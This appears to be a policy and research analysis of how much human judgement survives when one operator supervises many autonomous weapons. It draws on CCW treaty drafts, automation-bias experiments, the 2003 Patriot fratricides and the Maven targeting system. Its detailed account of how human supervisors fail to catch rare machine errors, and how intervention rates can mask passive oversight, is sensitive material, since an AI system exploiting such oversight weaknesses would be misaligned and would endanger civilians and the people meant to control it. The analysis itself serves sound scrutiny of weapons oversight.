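Suppose one operator launches 40 drones over a battlefield ten kilometres square. Each drone may attack one armoured vehicle within two hours and then disables itself. Before launch, the operator chooses one set of limits for all 40 drones, covering the type of target, the area, the time and the number of engagements. If a commander has assessed the plan's legality and can adequately foresee its effects, the plan appears to satisfy all five measures without requiring the operator to look at any vehicle before a drone hits it.

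Limits on targets, time and area do little to restrict how many weapons one person supervises, because setting them takes planning time that hardly grows with the number of drones. They reduce the harm that unattended weapons can cause, and a commander can better predict what a drone will meet in one valley over the next hour than across a province over two days. The limits therefore make it easier to justify having fewer supervisors, because decisions made before launch replace some of the work afterwards.

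A limit on the number of engagements comes closest to restricting the operator, but its effect depends on what counts as one weapon. If each of the 40 drones is a separate weapon with a limit of one engagement, one decision before launch permits 40 attacks. If the drones and their shared software form a single weapon, the same decision permits one attack, and the operator has to make 39 more decisions to carry out the rest. Which count applies is hard to settle in advance, because of Sari's point about networks. The draft also gives no figure for the limit, but its instruction to states to restrict the "scale of the operation" would let an army count attacks across the whole group.

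The rule on mission parameters could add to the operator's work during the attack. If the vehicles drive out of the permitted area, the drones are not allowed to extend it themselves, so many might request permission at once. As with the similar American rule, designers can avoid this by having the drones break off the attack. Turkey recorded its understanding that the rule lets a weapon act by itself within parameters that a person has already authorised.

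The draft also prohibits using an autonomous weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law of war requires. Forty drones that share information and divide up targets may be harder to predict than one, and a commander who could not foresee their combined effects would have to launch fewer. This prohibition is stronger than the five measures, which states only "should" take. But it mostly restates existing law, and it concerns what the commander can predict before launch. An operator could still be badly overloaded during an attack whose effects were easy to foresee.

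The draft contains only a weak requirement that a person be able to intervene. It accepts self-destruction or self-deactivation as an alternative to deactivation by a person, so a drone with a two-hour timer could satisfy the measure even if nobody could stop it before then. A timer works even if the radio link is jammed, but it would not protect a civilian whom the drone misidentifies after ten minutes. Even a real off switch need not limit the number of weapons one person supervises, because one command could stop all 40, although it is harder to notice in time that one of them has made a mistake.

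The draft also covers the operator's attention, asking states to provide understandable displays and training and to reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. If a government tested its operators and found that they stopped checking once they had more than five drones, it would have a reason to set a limit of five. However, the draft asks for measures against automation bias only "as much as possible" and sets no standard for how much bias is too much.

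### What changed before the final report

The experts adopted their report at the end of the session that officially closed on Friday, September 4, 2026. The meeting ended in the early hours of Saturday, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), but the official date was still Friday because the chair had proposed stopping the clock.

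The draft before delegates that week still included limits on targets, time, area and number of engagements. Human Rights Watch, in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), urged them to keep these limits. The limits probably survived in some form, since its later list of what was cut from the final version does not include them. That list consists of references to the design and development of weapons, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes.

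Removing the requirements for predictability and explainability matters for supervision because operators who cannot tell what a weapon is likely to do, or why it chose a target, have little basis for stopping it. Watching it more closely won't help much. The remaining duty to foresee a weapon's effects partly replaces these requirements before launch.

Human Rights Watch had also wanted an explicit ban on weapons that inherently lack human control. A November 2024 draft prohibited using weapons that operate without context-appropriate control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The December 2025 version replaced this prohibition with a requirement that such control "is needed". A critic could use a ban to argue that a particular weapon is illegal, but under the requirement would have to argue that an army has not taken enough measures.

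Even the requirement of control has uncertain legal weight. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text's references to control and human judgement add no new standard to existing law and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. France reminded delegates that the text was not a treaty and that they had no mandate to negotiate one, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcript.

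### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's members hold a review conference about every five years and decide by consensus, so majority support is not enough to open negotiations. Before the November 2026 conference, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating on autonomous weapons. Of these, 70 belonged to the convention, a majority of its members. By the middle of the conference, 98 states supported a legally binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

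The final session ended just before 5 a.m. on November 21. Members could not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, which the Guardian attributed to Russian objections. They agreed instead "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. The experts have two years to draw up the text, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026). The Guardian described the result as a collapse, while AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) described it as opening a path.

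Both descriptions are fair. The previous mandate was only to formulate elements, and the new one is to produce an agreement. But any member can still block the text, and the states that wanted a treaty did not get a commitment that the outcome will be binding.

Russia argues that existing law already covers these weapons and that they could reduce harm to civilians. Its delegate told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that Russia accepts the importance of human control but wants each state to decide what form it takes. Under that approach, a government could decide that one operator supervising a thousand weapons counts as human control.

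The United States also opposes new binding rules and considers existing law sufficient, according to a March Reuters story carried by ThePrint. At the conference it proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat. This fits its domestic policy, which leaves officials to decide how much human judgement is appropriate.

China's position is harder to classify. In September it supported developing rules within the convention and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. But in a 2022 paper to the experts it proposed to prohibit only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, defined partly by the fact that nobody could stop them once they had started. A weapon with an off switch would fall outside that category, even if its operator had too many other weapons to watch.

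Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty and wanted the members to negotiate it within a year. Austria had warned in September that another round of discussion without a clear goal would not resolve the remaining disputes. It also complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes to the text at the last minute.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which has a special role in promoting the law of war, regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate (ICRC (2026)). Its proposals go further than the September text. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not risk attacking civilians, the wounded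 or soldiers trying to surrender.

The Red Cross would allow autonomous attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus can be a lawful target only while it carries troops, so a decision made before launch may be out of date by the time of the strike, whereas a tank will still be a military object. This rule would reduce the need for a person to check each target, so it is unusually compatible with saving labour. It would not deal with the earlier case of a tank parked beside a hospital.

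### The standards compared

British policy, which the Ministry of Defence set out in 2022, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its operating limits beforehand. NATO's principles, adopted in 2021, cover military AI in general and call for appropriate judgement and care, clear human responsibility, and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

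Brazil delivered the joint statement of September 2025 for 42 countries, which declared the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* reports that France and Germany joined the statement but Britain did not. The statement sets no separate standard, so the table gives the measures in the December 2025 version of the rolling text. The row for the Red Cross combines its 2021 and 2026 recommendations.

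| Standard | Who must exercise judgement | When | Over how many attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | People, as the context requires. Open: which people | While supervising, or when setting limits beforehand. Open: when setting limits is enough | No number |
| NATO | People with clear responsibility. Open: their rank and role | During development and use. Open: whether before each attack | No number |
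| 42 states (rolling text) | People in a responsible chain of command. Open: how they share the work | As the context requires. Open: whether anyone must watch after launch | A limit on autonomous engagements. Open: the figure, and what counts as one weapon |
| Red Cross | Commanders and operators | Before launch, with supervision and a chance to intervene. Open: how much time each decision needs | A specific attack, and none on people. Open: how many strikes one attack may include |

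The British standard would probably permit the 40 drones if officials decided that limits set before launch suited the context. That decision might be reasonable in an empty desert and much harder to defend in a town, but the policy leaves it to the government that wants to use the weapon. NATO's principles are even easier to satisfy on paper, because a named commander and a working off switch would meet much of what they require. The principles also apply to software that only recommends targets, which the rolling text may not cover.

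The Red Cross's 2021 recommendations would require more, including effective supervision, timely intervention, and limits on duration, area and scale so that people can exercise judgement about a specific attack. An operator who could not follow 40 drones at once would struggle to supervise them effectively. The commander might reply that all 40 strikes belong to one attack on one armoured force. That is plausible if the vehicles are moving together, but much less plausible if they are scattered over a hundred square kilometres. If the drones were targeting infantry, the Red Cross would prohibit the launch even with one operator for every drone.

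## Does a supervisor who rarely intervenes still exercise judgement?

American policy and the Geneva draft both allow a supervisor to let most attacks go ahead. A supervisor who does this may be exercising judgement, by examining every target and agreeing with the machine, or may have stopped looking. Experiments show that people who watch a mostly reliable machine often become less attentive and miss its rare mistakes, but also that people with too much to do judge badly. Most of the participants were students or members of the public, so we should be somewhat cautious about applying the results to soldiers.

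### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account of the problem is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which concerns industrial plants. Bainbridge argued that automating a process can add to the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. Designers automate because they think people are unreliable, but they can automate only the tasks they understand. The operator keeps the rest, including unforeseen emergencies. These are the hardest cases, and the operator has less practice at handling them, because the skill of controlling a plant comes from doing it every day.

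Bainbridge found a similar problem with monitoring, where a designer installs a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, then asks a person to check those decisions. Even a motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which need human intervention least often, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

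The argument applies only partly to weapons. A plant operator may have to take over the controls, while a drone supervisor usually only has to stop an attack, which takes no manual skill. But the supervisor still has to recognise a target that should not be attacked. Someone who sees only the cases the software cannot resolve, such as a vehicle half hidden under trees beside a school, gets little practice at judging ordinary ones.

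### Attention during long watches

In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues had people supervise a simulated group of unmanned vehicles for four hours. Software scheduled the vehicles' work, sometimes badly, and needed input from the operator only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants were distracted for almost half of the time. Over the session, they became less able to keep their attention on the task, but they generally reacted faster to events generated by the system.

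Distraction did not always ruin performance. The second-best participant was distracted for almost a third of the session but kept switching attention back to the vehicles. Looking back every few minutes may be enough to catch a vehicle circling in the wrong place, but it would not work for a weapon that attacks unless someone objects within 30 seconds.

Researchers disagree about why attention fades. According to Wohleber and colleagues (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, the psychologist Peter Hancock blames laboratory displays that bore people and take away their sense of control, faults that real workplaces may not share. Joel Warm and his colleagues argue that automation pushes operators from active control into monitoring, however good the display is. Better design could solve much of the problem if Hancock is right, whereas Warm's account implies that the problem will grow as machines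 do more. Military drone missions are often monotonous, so even outside the laboratory, crews may face the conditions that Hancock criticises.

### Rare mistakes

People are worse at finding things that seldom appear. Untrained people can miss an object 40 percent of the time or more when it is present in 10 percent of pictures or fewer, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. In a simulated baggage check described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50 percent to 1 percent quadrupled the miss rate.

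Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, but they did not become measurably worse at telling targets from other objects. The average shift was large, at 1.8 standard deviations, and professional radiologists and baggage screeners showed no reliable difference from novices. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest effects, which suggests that some weaker results went unpublished.

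For someone approving targets, the rare event is the machine's mistake, so a tendency to answer "nothing here" would mean approving the attack. This is an inference from a different task. Searching a picture for a shape is easier to define than judging whether software has confused a tractor with a rocket launcher.

The effect weakens the case for having a person check every detection. In the earlier invented example, the software handled 950 detections without consulting the operator, and eight were wrong. An operator who checked all 950 would encounter fewer than one error per hundred and, with a miss rate of 40 percent, would catch about five of the eight. The 50 uncertain detections sent to the operator contained 12 errors, or nearly one in four, so people would probably be more alert to errors when checking those. Consulting the operator only when the software is uncertain therefore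 has an advantage beyond saving time, although the operator still doesn't see the errors in detections that the software classed as certain.

Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies that told participants after each answer whether it was right. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that nothing was there, which teaches people to expect nothing. After a long run of successful strikes, an operator whose software is usually right might likewise learn to expect no errors. Operators who seldom find out what they hit may not develop that expectation, but they also lose a chance to learn from their mistakes.

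Wandering attention may explain many of the misses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10 percent of displays for one group and 50 percent for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses, also accounting for the target's rarity did little to improve the explanation.

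Dewis and colleagues conclude more cautiously that rarity probably also has a direct effect. They relied on participants' reports of their own thoughts and did not assign anyone to daydream, so they could not establish cause as firmly as their title suggests. The cause matters because shorter shifts might help a person whose mind wanders, but would do less for one who pays attention and has come to expect the machine to be right.

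### Catching up with events

A supervisor who notices a problem still has to understand it before acting. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied this with a navigation task and an expert system, a program that gives advice based on stored rules. When the system failed, people with a poor grasp of the situation took longer to decide on their own. Endsley and Kiris mainly blamed a shift from active to passive thinking, since people who watch a program choose a route may not know the reasons for it, as they would if they had worked it out themselves. How much awareness operators lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept.

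If a supervisor has 30 seconds to veto an attack and needs 20 of them to work out which drone sent the request, where it is and what it has detected, only ten remain to decide whether the attack is right. A supervisor who had followed the drone from the start could spend nearly all 30 on that decision.

Which task the software takes over also matters. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, gave 30 people a simulated control task at various levels of automation, with several failures. While the software worked, performance benefited most from having it carry out the chosen actions. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. Letting software choose among the options lowered workload and improved awareness, but only slightly improved performance.

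Automating the physical work caused problems when the software failed, while automating the choice left people better informed. This complicates the advice to automate flying and leave the choice of target to a person. But a supervisor can be aware of a machine's choice without having made it, and might know exactly which truck a drone was about to hit without having considered whether it was a lawful target.

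Endsley (2017), in *From Here to Autonomy*, calls the wider problem an automation conundrum. As a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, its supervisors become less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over when needed. Engineers therefore cannot assume that human supervision will stay as good as it was when they tested an earlier, less reliable version, though this does not mean that a less reliable weapon would be safer.

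### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias leads people to make errors of omission, when they fail to act because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, when they follow its wrong advice. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that both affect experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals, and that training or instructions could not prevent them. They also found that people are most likely to check an automated task too little when other tasks compete for their attention, so boredom is not the only cause of automation bias.

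#### Redirecting missiles

An experiment on the Tomahawk missile shows how advice can speed up decisions and also mislead people. The US Navy was developing a version that operators could redirect in flight, and expected to launch as many as 128 in one strike. Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, tested whether software should recommend which missile to send to a new target. Sixty-four engineering students, each with about an hour and a half of training, worked from a printed table of missiles, targets and the time left to decide. Each student did one trial with the table alone and one with circles ranking three possible missiles.

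For half of the students, the recommendation was wrong because they had intelligence that the software could not take into account. Students decided significantly faster with recommendations, whether these were right or wrong. Recommendations did not significantly change accuracy overall, but students chose the right missile significantly less often when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in forty (p = 0.024).

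The researchers caution that this does not prove the recommendations caused the mistakes, because taking account of extra intelligence may also have made the problem harder. They still thought the risk serious enough to change the design. In their next prototype, software listed the missiles that could reach the target but did not rank them. This still spared operators a tedious search through fuel levels and warheads, but left the final choice to them.

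Cummings and Guerlain cite similar results for airline pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots given accurate computer advice did better than pilots given none, but those given wrong advice did worse. The value of advice thus depends on how often it is wrong, how bad the resulting mistakes are, and whether people follow it.

#### AI advice and the general public

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries: Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, the United States, Australia, China, Japan and South Korea. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI program or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

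People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice an estimated 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with somewhat more background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, while people who know more understand its limits. If so, a short introduction to an AI system might make soldiers trust it too much.

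The survey is weaker evidence for that conclusion than its size suggests. It compared people who already differed in knowledge and did not train anyone. The figure for the most knowledgeable is based on few people, because three-quarters of participants scored below about a third of the maximum on the background scale. A changed answer was also not necessarily a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right.

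#### Officer cadets

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could work out the right answer from the picture.

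| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of the trials compared | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of the trials compared | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. This may be because the cadets were better at the task, since the civilians' practice score was about what guessing between two answers would give. But the difference remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI. The researchers think training may explain it, but the experiment did not test that.

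The last row probably exaggerates distrust of AI, because Kahn and colleagues counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer. The comparison covers 516 cadet trials, nearly all of the roughly 520 easier trials with AI advice, so it appears to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. In those trials, a cadet who kept a correct first answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

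Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 percent) as when they described it as still in testing (4.6 percent). The description made almost no difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-judged trust, but it also means that cadets depend on the description being true. In the experiment, the description had no connection with whether the advice was right, so a false assurance of testing would have influenced the cadets more than the civilians.

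Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The results are encouraging, but the conditions were easier than in a targeting cell. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, so it did not test how people perform after hours of watching a screen. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, whereas an operator approving a proposed target usually sees the machine's answer first. The experiment could not measure errors of omission, such as failing to notice an aircraft that the software had missed.

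Even a well-trained officer may have little freedom to overrule the machine. Kahn and colleagues note that an army's procedures could require its personnel to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, and the fault would then lie with senior commanders, not the operator. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* also examines organisational policy, comparing the Navy's Aegis system with the Army's Patriot, which shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

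### Too little work and too much

None of this shows that people judge better when they do everything themselves. Operators perform worse above the 70 percent threshold, and traffic jams and network failures overloaded even the expert OFFSET commanders. An operator struggling to keep a drone flying has little attention left to judge what is on the ground.

People under pressure can also reject a machine that is right, so more human control does not always prevent a disaster. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

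Automation can relieve this pressure. In an experiment that compared three automated aids for supervising a technical process, participants did better at their main task and a second task with the aids than by hand, and felt less workload. But they had trouble returning to manual work after using the most automated aid, and complacency and automation bias appeared at every level of automation.

#### Switching tasks back and forth

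Adaptive automation is meant to prevent both boredom and overload by moving tasks between the operator and the machine during the work. The operator can start the change, or software can do so when the operator's performance drops.

In a 1996 flight simulation experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, participants steered and managed fuel while an automated system handled the engines, and they had to notice when it failed. Everyone did this poorly for the first 40 minutes. Some then took over the engine task for ten minutes before returning it to the automation, and afterwards they detected significantly more failures than those who never had. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) cites this work as evidence that people cannot simply forget about a task once a machine performs it. It also warns against turning active controllers into passive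 monitors, especially when society still holds them responsible for the result.

A weapons crew could use the same method by having operators identify some targets without the software's help. This would take time, so each person could supervise fewer machines. The crew would also need quiet periods to do it, because handing work back to an operator during an attack would add to the overload.

#### Where the freed attention goes

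In another experiment, software ran participants' main task for 20, 40 or 60 percent of the time while they also monitored a second display. The longer the software ran the main task, the better they did at monitoring the display. Automation did free their attention, which went to the other job they had been given. In a weapons crew, that job could be studying targets or supervising more machines.

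Suppose an operator has five drones, and each one needs six minutes of steering and four minutes of target checks every hour. The work takes 50 minutes. An autopilot removes the steering and leaves 20 minutes of checks. A commander can use the saving in different ways:

| | Drones | Checking time per drone | Total work per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the autopilot | 5 | 4 minutes | 50 minutes |
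| More time for targets | 5 | 8 minutes | 40 minutes |
| More drones | 10 | 4 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Many more drones | 20 | 2 minutes | 40 minutes |

The operator is equally busy in the last three rows, but has between two and eight minutes to judge each drone's targets. Using ten drones is reasonable if the operator can remember what each is doing, since every drone gets as much checking as before. With 20 drones, the autopilot has saved labour but reduced the operator's judgement of targets, even though it never chose one.

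The experiments cannot show which row an army will pick, because that is a staffing decision. Armed forces that automate because they lack operators have an obvious reason to add drones. A company could do well in the Pentagon's Orchestrator contest without giving anyone more time to think about targets, because the contest has no announced test of the commander's understanding.

### What an intervention rate can show

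An army that wants to show that its weapons work well might point out that supervisors stop only 1 percent of proposed attacks. Critics might use the same figure as evidence that the supervisors approve everything. The rate depends on both the machine and the person:

intervention rate = (share of proposals that are wrong × share of those that the supervisor stops) + (share that are right × share of those that the supervisor stops)

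Very different situations can therefore produce the same rate. These invented cases each involve 1,000 proposed attacks:

| | Wrong proposals | Wrong ones stopped | Right ones stopped | Intervention rate | Wrong attacks carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good machine, attentive supervisor | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1% | 0 |
| Poor machine, passive supervisor | 50 | 10 | 0 | 1% | 40 |
| Good machine, supervisor who stops attacks almost at random | 10 | 2 | 8 | 1% | 8 |

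A falling intervention rate is just as ambiguous, because a more accurate machine and a less alert supervisor may both contribute to it. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of automation bias with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose engineers cut a machine's wrong proposals from 50 per thousand to 10, and its supervisor, growing used to its success, goes from catching 80 percent of them to catching 40 percent. Interventions fall from 40 to 4. Wrong attacks also fall, from 10 to 6, so the public is safer even though the supervisor is doing a worse job. If the supervisor had still caught 80 percent, only 2 wrong attacks would have gone ahead.

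Someone who cares only about the number of mistakes might accept that result. Someone who thinks a person should decide whom a weapon kills will find it harder to accept, because the supervisor contributes less to each decision as the machine improves. The intervention rate also doesn't measure judgements about anything other than the machine's errors. A supervisor who sees a hospital beside a tank, weighs the danger to patients and approves the attack is counted the same as one who never notices the hospital, because neither intervenes.

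An army needs evidence from outside the approval process to tell these supervisors apart. Investigators could establish afterwards which attacks were wrong, or trainers could plant known errors. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* examines a related method for rare targets. The time spent on each target is useful evidence only at the extremes. Half a second is too short to study a picture, but a person can stare at one for a minute while thinking about something else.

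A supervisor's rate of intervention is informative when the army knows how often the machine is wrong. If tests in similar conditions showed that 2 percent of its proposals were mistaken, an attentive supervisor should stop about 20 in every thousand. A supervisor who stopped three would probably be missing most of the errors, unless the targets were unusually easy. But an enemy who starts using decoys can raise the machine's error rate without the crew knowing. A passive supervisor would then look attentive when judged against the old test result.

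## What has happened where armed forces reduced the human part?

In Iraq in 2003, the US Army let its Patriot air-defence system select and fire at targets with little human involvement, and the system shot down two friendly aircraft. Since then, American and Israeli targeting staff have adopted software that proposes targets for people to approve, and Ukrainian and Russian pilots have flown drones that steer themselves in the last part of an attack. The evidence is strongest for Patriot, because investigators examined the wreckage and published their findings. For the other cases, the evidence comes mostly from journalists' anonymous sources, the armed forces and companies that sell the software.

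### Patriot in Iraq

Patriot fires missiles at aircraft and at incoming ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only after an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The crew then no longer chooses the target or decides to fire, but can still abort a missile in flight.

John Hawley is an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower, where the sky is more crowded and the computer is more likely to misidentify something. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step, and crews switched it on against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. Afterwards the Army relied on it more, while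 training operators less and staffing the crews with less experienced people. Hawley had warned against this in a 1992 paper.

#### The Tornado

On March 22, 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew's screen showed it coming straight at them. They sent a signal asking the aircraft to identify itself as friendly and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired a missile that killed both airmen.

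The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight contributory factors. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault the crew did not know about. The battery had no codes for a second identification system that all coalition aircraft used, perhaps because its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world and were so broad that a descending jet met them.

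If the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on teaching them to spot false alarms. US Central Command, which ran the war, mainly blamed the Tornado's transponder. It found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, and nobody faced discipline, according to the American Forces Press Service (2004).

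#### The F-18

Commanders then had batteries stay in automatic mode but keep their launchers on standby, so Patriot could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. The commanders apparently wanted a second look at each target before a launch.

The safeguard failed when radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes that the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The missile's own radar seeker searched for the ballistic missile but found a US Navy F-18, which the missile destroyed. The launch followed a human decision, but the officer did not realise that the order would make a launcher fire.

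An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do.

#### What the investigators concluded

Patriot also engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

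But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. Patriot mistakenly engaged two friendly aircraft, about one for every 20,000 sorties. Those two were nearly one in five of the 11 targets it engaged. When real enemies are this rare, a system can be right about almost every aircraft it detects and still be wrong in a large share of its attacks.

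The Defense Science Board found three main shortfalls: the identification equipment performed badly, air-defence units shared too little information, and Patriot's largely automatic operation did not suit airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control, but accepted that heavy missile attacks would need a design like the existing one.

After the F-18 incident, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask permission, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, so nobody learned what harm the rule would have done.

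Hawley doubts that requiring human control has much effect unless the person can exercise it. In his experience, developers and users considered the requirement met if somebody was at the console. He calls an automated system with a poorly trained crew a "de facto fully automated system". The Army later taught crews to question Patriot's classifications, but in 2017 Hawley was still seeing similar errors in tests, especially when events didn't follow the script. An Army general had asked him how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise reliably under such conditions, though he still supports automatic firing against large missile attacks.

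This evidence is unusually good because British investigators had the aircraft's data recorder and witnesses from both countries, and because Hawley made his prediction 11 years before the incidents. But the Defense Science Board's full report remains classified, and there were so many contributory factors that nobody can say how much difference a better-trained crew would have made.

### The Maven Smart System

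The Maven Smart System speeds up the work that leads to a decision to fire, whereas Patriot's automatic mode took over the decision itself. The system is decision-support software, which proposes targets or actions for a person to approve. It was built mainly by the company Palantir and grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video.

Maven Smart System combines satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, US Central Command's version used 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition programs put a yellow box around a possible target. An analyst can check the label, and a user can then compare the aircraft or missiles within reach, order the strike and watch the result. Staff previously used eight or nine separate systems for this. Drew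 Cukor, the Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, said his colleagues used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it.

Maven thus removes much of the searching, copying and matching. Defense One describes further stages in the traditional process, in which a specialist matches targets with munitions, a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of different strikes, and planners turn the results into orders. Shortening the clerical work in these stages takes no judgement away from anyone, but shortening the lawyer's part might take some away.

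#### From 2,000 people to 20

The best-known figure on Maven's labour savings comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study for the research centre CSET. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in a series of exercises that ended with live fire at practice targets. Its targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 people and was reputed to be the most efficient in US military history.

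A hundredfold reduction would still be large after a generous allowance for error, but the comparison includes no count of wrong targets for either cell. One cell was working in an exercise and the other in a war, where the enemy hides and civilians move about. Probasco and her colleagues interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one exercise to study how the Army developed the software, not how accurately people used it.

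Army leaders hope that Maven will let firing units make a thousand good decisions an hour, counting both targets they choose and targets they dismiss. If a cell of 20 split these decisions evenly, with one person on each, that person would have 72 seconds. That is longer than the Tornado's attackers had, but the person would have to learn everything they needed to know about the target in that time.

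The exercises also provide an example of good supervision. Soldiers noticed that an image-recognition program was performing less well as the weather changed, and they worked with its developers to improve it. They could do this because they used the program often and had the developers at hand.

On March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a programme of record, which gives it a formal place in the Pentagon's budget. The 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system for managing attacks. By then the software was already in use in a major war.

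#### The campaign against Iran

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on February 28, 2026. According to CSIS, that was ten times what was possible before Maven. Harding's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) puts the total at 5,500 American strikes after 11 days. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets after 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

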